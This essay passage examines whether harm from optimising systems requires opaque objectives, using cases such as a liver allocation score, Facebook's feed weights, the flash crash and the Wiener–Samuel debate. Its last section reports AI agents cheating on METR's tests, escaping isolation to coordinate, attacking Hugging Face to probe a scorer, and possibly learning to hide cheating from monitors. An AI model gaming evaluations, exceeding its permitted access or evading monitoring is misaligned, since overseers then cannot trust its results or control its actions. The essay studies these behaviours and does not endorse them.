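The selling program, whose rule fits in one sentence, is a second, weaker counterexample, because researchers still disagree about how much of the crash it caused.

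More generally, we should expect exceptions because being able to read an objective doesn't make it safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that an incomplete objective eventually does harm doesn't depend on how the optimiser works. Marklund and colleagues apply their result about catastrophe both to objectives people write in code and to those a network learns from data.

### Objections to the counterexamples

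A critic can fairly exclude the two feeds from the list because their prediction models were unreadable, but the feeds are still evidence against the idea that harm requires a hidden goal. If Facebook had replaced its prediction software with a perfect forecaster whose every step was public, the invented quarrel between strangers would still have scored more than twice as much as the holiday photograph, because the difference came from the weights. The unreadable models may have done additional harm, and nobody outside the companies can rule that out.

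Another objection is that people can understand every part of a system without understanding the whole. This is a good objection in the case of the flash crash, since nobody could understand the whole market, but it doesn't apply to the liver score, which calculates each patient's benefit from a given liver separately. Anyone who entered the same patient twice with different ages could see how age changed the score.

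The service apparently didn't foresee how large the effect would be, so a critic could argue that it still didn't understand the scheme as a whole. But if a lack of foresight counts as opacity, the claim becomes true by definition and gives designers no reason to prefer a readable system.

The fully readable cases were also mostly small or quickly repaired. GenProg hurt nobody, the booksellers probably lost a few customers, and share prices soon recovered from the flash crash. The liver score is the exception, because it ranks people for a scarce, life-saving operation and the service has taken years to correct it.

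Still, this objection has some force. A formula that ranks patients can't search for new ways to raise its score, as the boat did, which limits the harm it can cause. Nearly all the systems that now search well enough to badly surprise their owners are neural networks, which are also unreadable. According to theory, the danger comes from the search, but we can't use the recorded cases to separate the effects of search from those of opacity, because hardly anyone has built a readable system that searches as well as a large network. The cases show that harm doesn't require opacity, but they don't settle whether very severe harm comes mostly from opaque systems in practice.

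The last objection is that the systems' owners chose to accept some of these harms. The transplant service went ahead after a warning. Facebook's chief executive would not accept a wider fix if it materially lowered the company's own measure. If an owner knows about a harm and accepts it, the system hasn't gone wrong from the owner's point of view, and calling it "specification gaming" may understate the owner's responsibility.

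This objection is often right, but it doesn't support the claim about opacity. Owners who knowingly accept a harm must understand the system well enough to foresee it, so a chosen harm is an even clearer case of harm without opacity. However, a chosen harm is poor evidence that optimisation surprises people, and a better measure won't prevent it. The health-risk score is a better example of a real mistake, because even a hospital that cared only about money would have done better with a different label, so nobody had a reason to prefer the one they used.

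### What being able to read the systems achieved

Being able to read a system helped most once someone suspected a fault. Because the liver formula was public, Attia, Rowe and colleagues could use simulation to trace the error about cancer. Comparing waiting times alone would have left several explanations open.

Knowing the mechanism also let the owners see which part to change. Facebook could set the weight of one reaction to zero, and the health-risk score's developer could replace the label and keep the rest. X gave up some of this ability when it replaced its hand-made features with a transformer.

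Publication also helped outsiders. It let surgeons build the calculator that Sarah Meredith used and let anyone check the claim that X no longer favoured replies. But publication makes a score easier to game, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

The people who foresaw trouble did so without reading learned parameters; the patient group and the Facebook employee worked from the objective alone. GenProg's users could read every program it produced, yet the first empty list still surprised them. A clear statement of the objective seems to have helped people foresee trouble more than access to the mechanism did, but only if they thought about how others would respond.

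Readable rules did not make anyone faster, and regulators still took a long time to reconstruct the flash crash. Nor did such rules give anyone a motive to act, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume when they propose updating the proxy as a remedy.

### Criticism that arrives too late

The problem of speed is older than any of these systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he warned that a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism may then come too late to matter.

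Wiener imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing about this factory is opaque, since the owner chose the objective and could presumably have checked how many unsold bottles were in the warehouse.

An off switch isn't enough in such a case, because someone who doesn't know what a machine is doing won't know when to turn it off. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't feel the position of his limbs and so can't stand up. The fund in the flash crash had a similar problem. It could presumably have stopped its program at any time, but it had only minutes to see why it should.

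Wiener's warning doesn't cover every case. Critics of the liver score and Facebook's formula spoke up in plenty of time before the launches, but the owners went ahead.

Wiener drew part of his evidence from a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, without specifying how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that their makers do not completely control such machines.

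In his reply in *Science* that September, Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from those by rules the programmer set. He added that, except for occasional malfunctions, a machine's output contains nothing that someone hasn't put in.

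The cases support Samuel's view that machines have no will of their own. The boat's circling, the low rank of young liver patients and the fund's frantic selling can all be explained by what people specified. Samuel offered this as a reason not to worry, but people can fail to foresee the results of their own specifications. GenProg's empty list followed from tests its users had written, although none of them had thought of it. Samuel and Wiener could both be right, because Samuel's argument shows who is responsible for such a result, while Wiener was concerned with whether those people would find out in time.

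Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He still held this view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), where he judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". He preferred a calmer essay from 1952, in which Wiener had attributed the danger to "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That phrase describes most of the seven systems rather well, which suggests that the two men's views were closer than their quarrel implies.

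### Agents that nobody can read

Samuel's reply is harder to apply to current AI agents, which are large language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Their developers specify how to train them, but the training produces a network whose tendencies nobody specified in detail.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this horizon as the time people would need for tasks the model completes half the time. On some tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test or used methods the instructions ruled out, and it did so more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

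| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Part of the spread comes from a shortage of long tasks, since discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of them. The rest arises because METR's staff could see that the model had cheated on a task, but no one could tell from the results whether it could have done the task honestly. There was no such doubt about GenProg's empty list, because anyone could read the whole program and see that it couldn't sort anything.

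A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

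The objective explains some of this. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that an unintended flaw in the test had made impossible. They could pass only by cheating, so we don't need a hidden goal to explain the cheating itself. One could have predicted it from the scoring rule, much as one can predict the circling bicycle.

The rest is harder to predict. The agents assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their joint effort into getting round this check. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented it. If so, someone who knew exactly how the scoring rule ran would have misjudged what the agents would do. In the seven earlier cases, the formula as it ran was the best guide to the system's behaviour.

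One effect of opacity is uncertainty about motive. The score fully explains why the boat went in circles. To find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. Other motives included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials.

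The motive matters because it helps predict what an agent will do next time. If an agent breaks into a company only to learn about a scorer, publishing the scorer's rules might prevent the next break-in, but it will make little difference if training has made the agent seek access wherever it can.

The other uncertainty is which learned behaviours will generalise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a training score isn't enough to predict this because it compresses many qualities into one number. Very different behaviours can get the same score, such as writing a valid proof and fabricating one that looks just as good. Training that rewards both equally doesn't determine which habit the model acquires. They also describe recent evidence that a model which learns harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive its overseers in other settings. On their account, the model has learned to treat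 satisfying the evaluator as separate from doing the task. They present this framework as a hypothesis, and it is hard to test without better ways to see what a network has learned.

METR wants independent investigators to examine the same gap after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. For the liver score, one can answer the second question by entering another patient's data.

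Opacity also makes good results harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

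A fall in recorded cheating can mean that an agent cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. Suppose that monitors catch 80% of an agent's cheating and record it on 10% of tasks, so the agent actually cheats on 12.5%. After further training, the monitors record cheating on only 1% of tasks. If they still catch 80% of it, the true rate has fallen to 1.25%. But if the agent has become better at hiding and they now catch only 8%, the true rate is still 12.5%. The developer cannot distinguish these cases from the monitoring record alone and would need other evidence, such as a test in which it already knows which attempts were dishonest.
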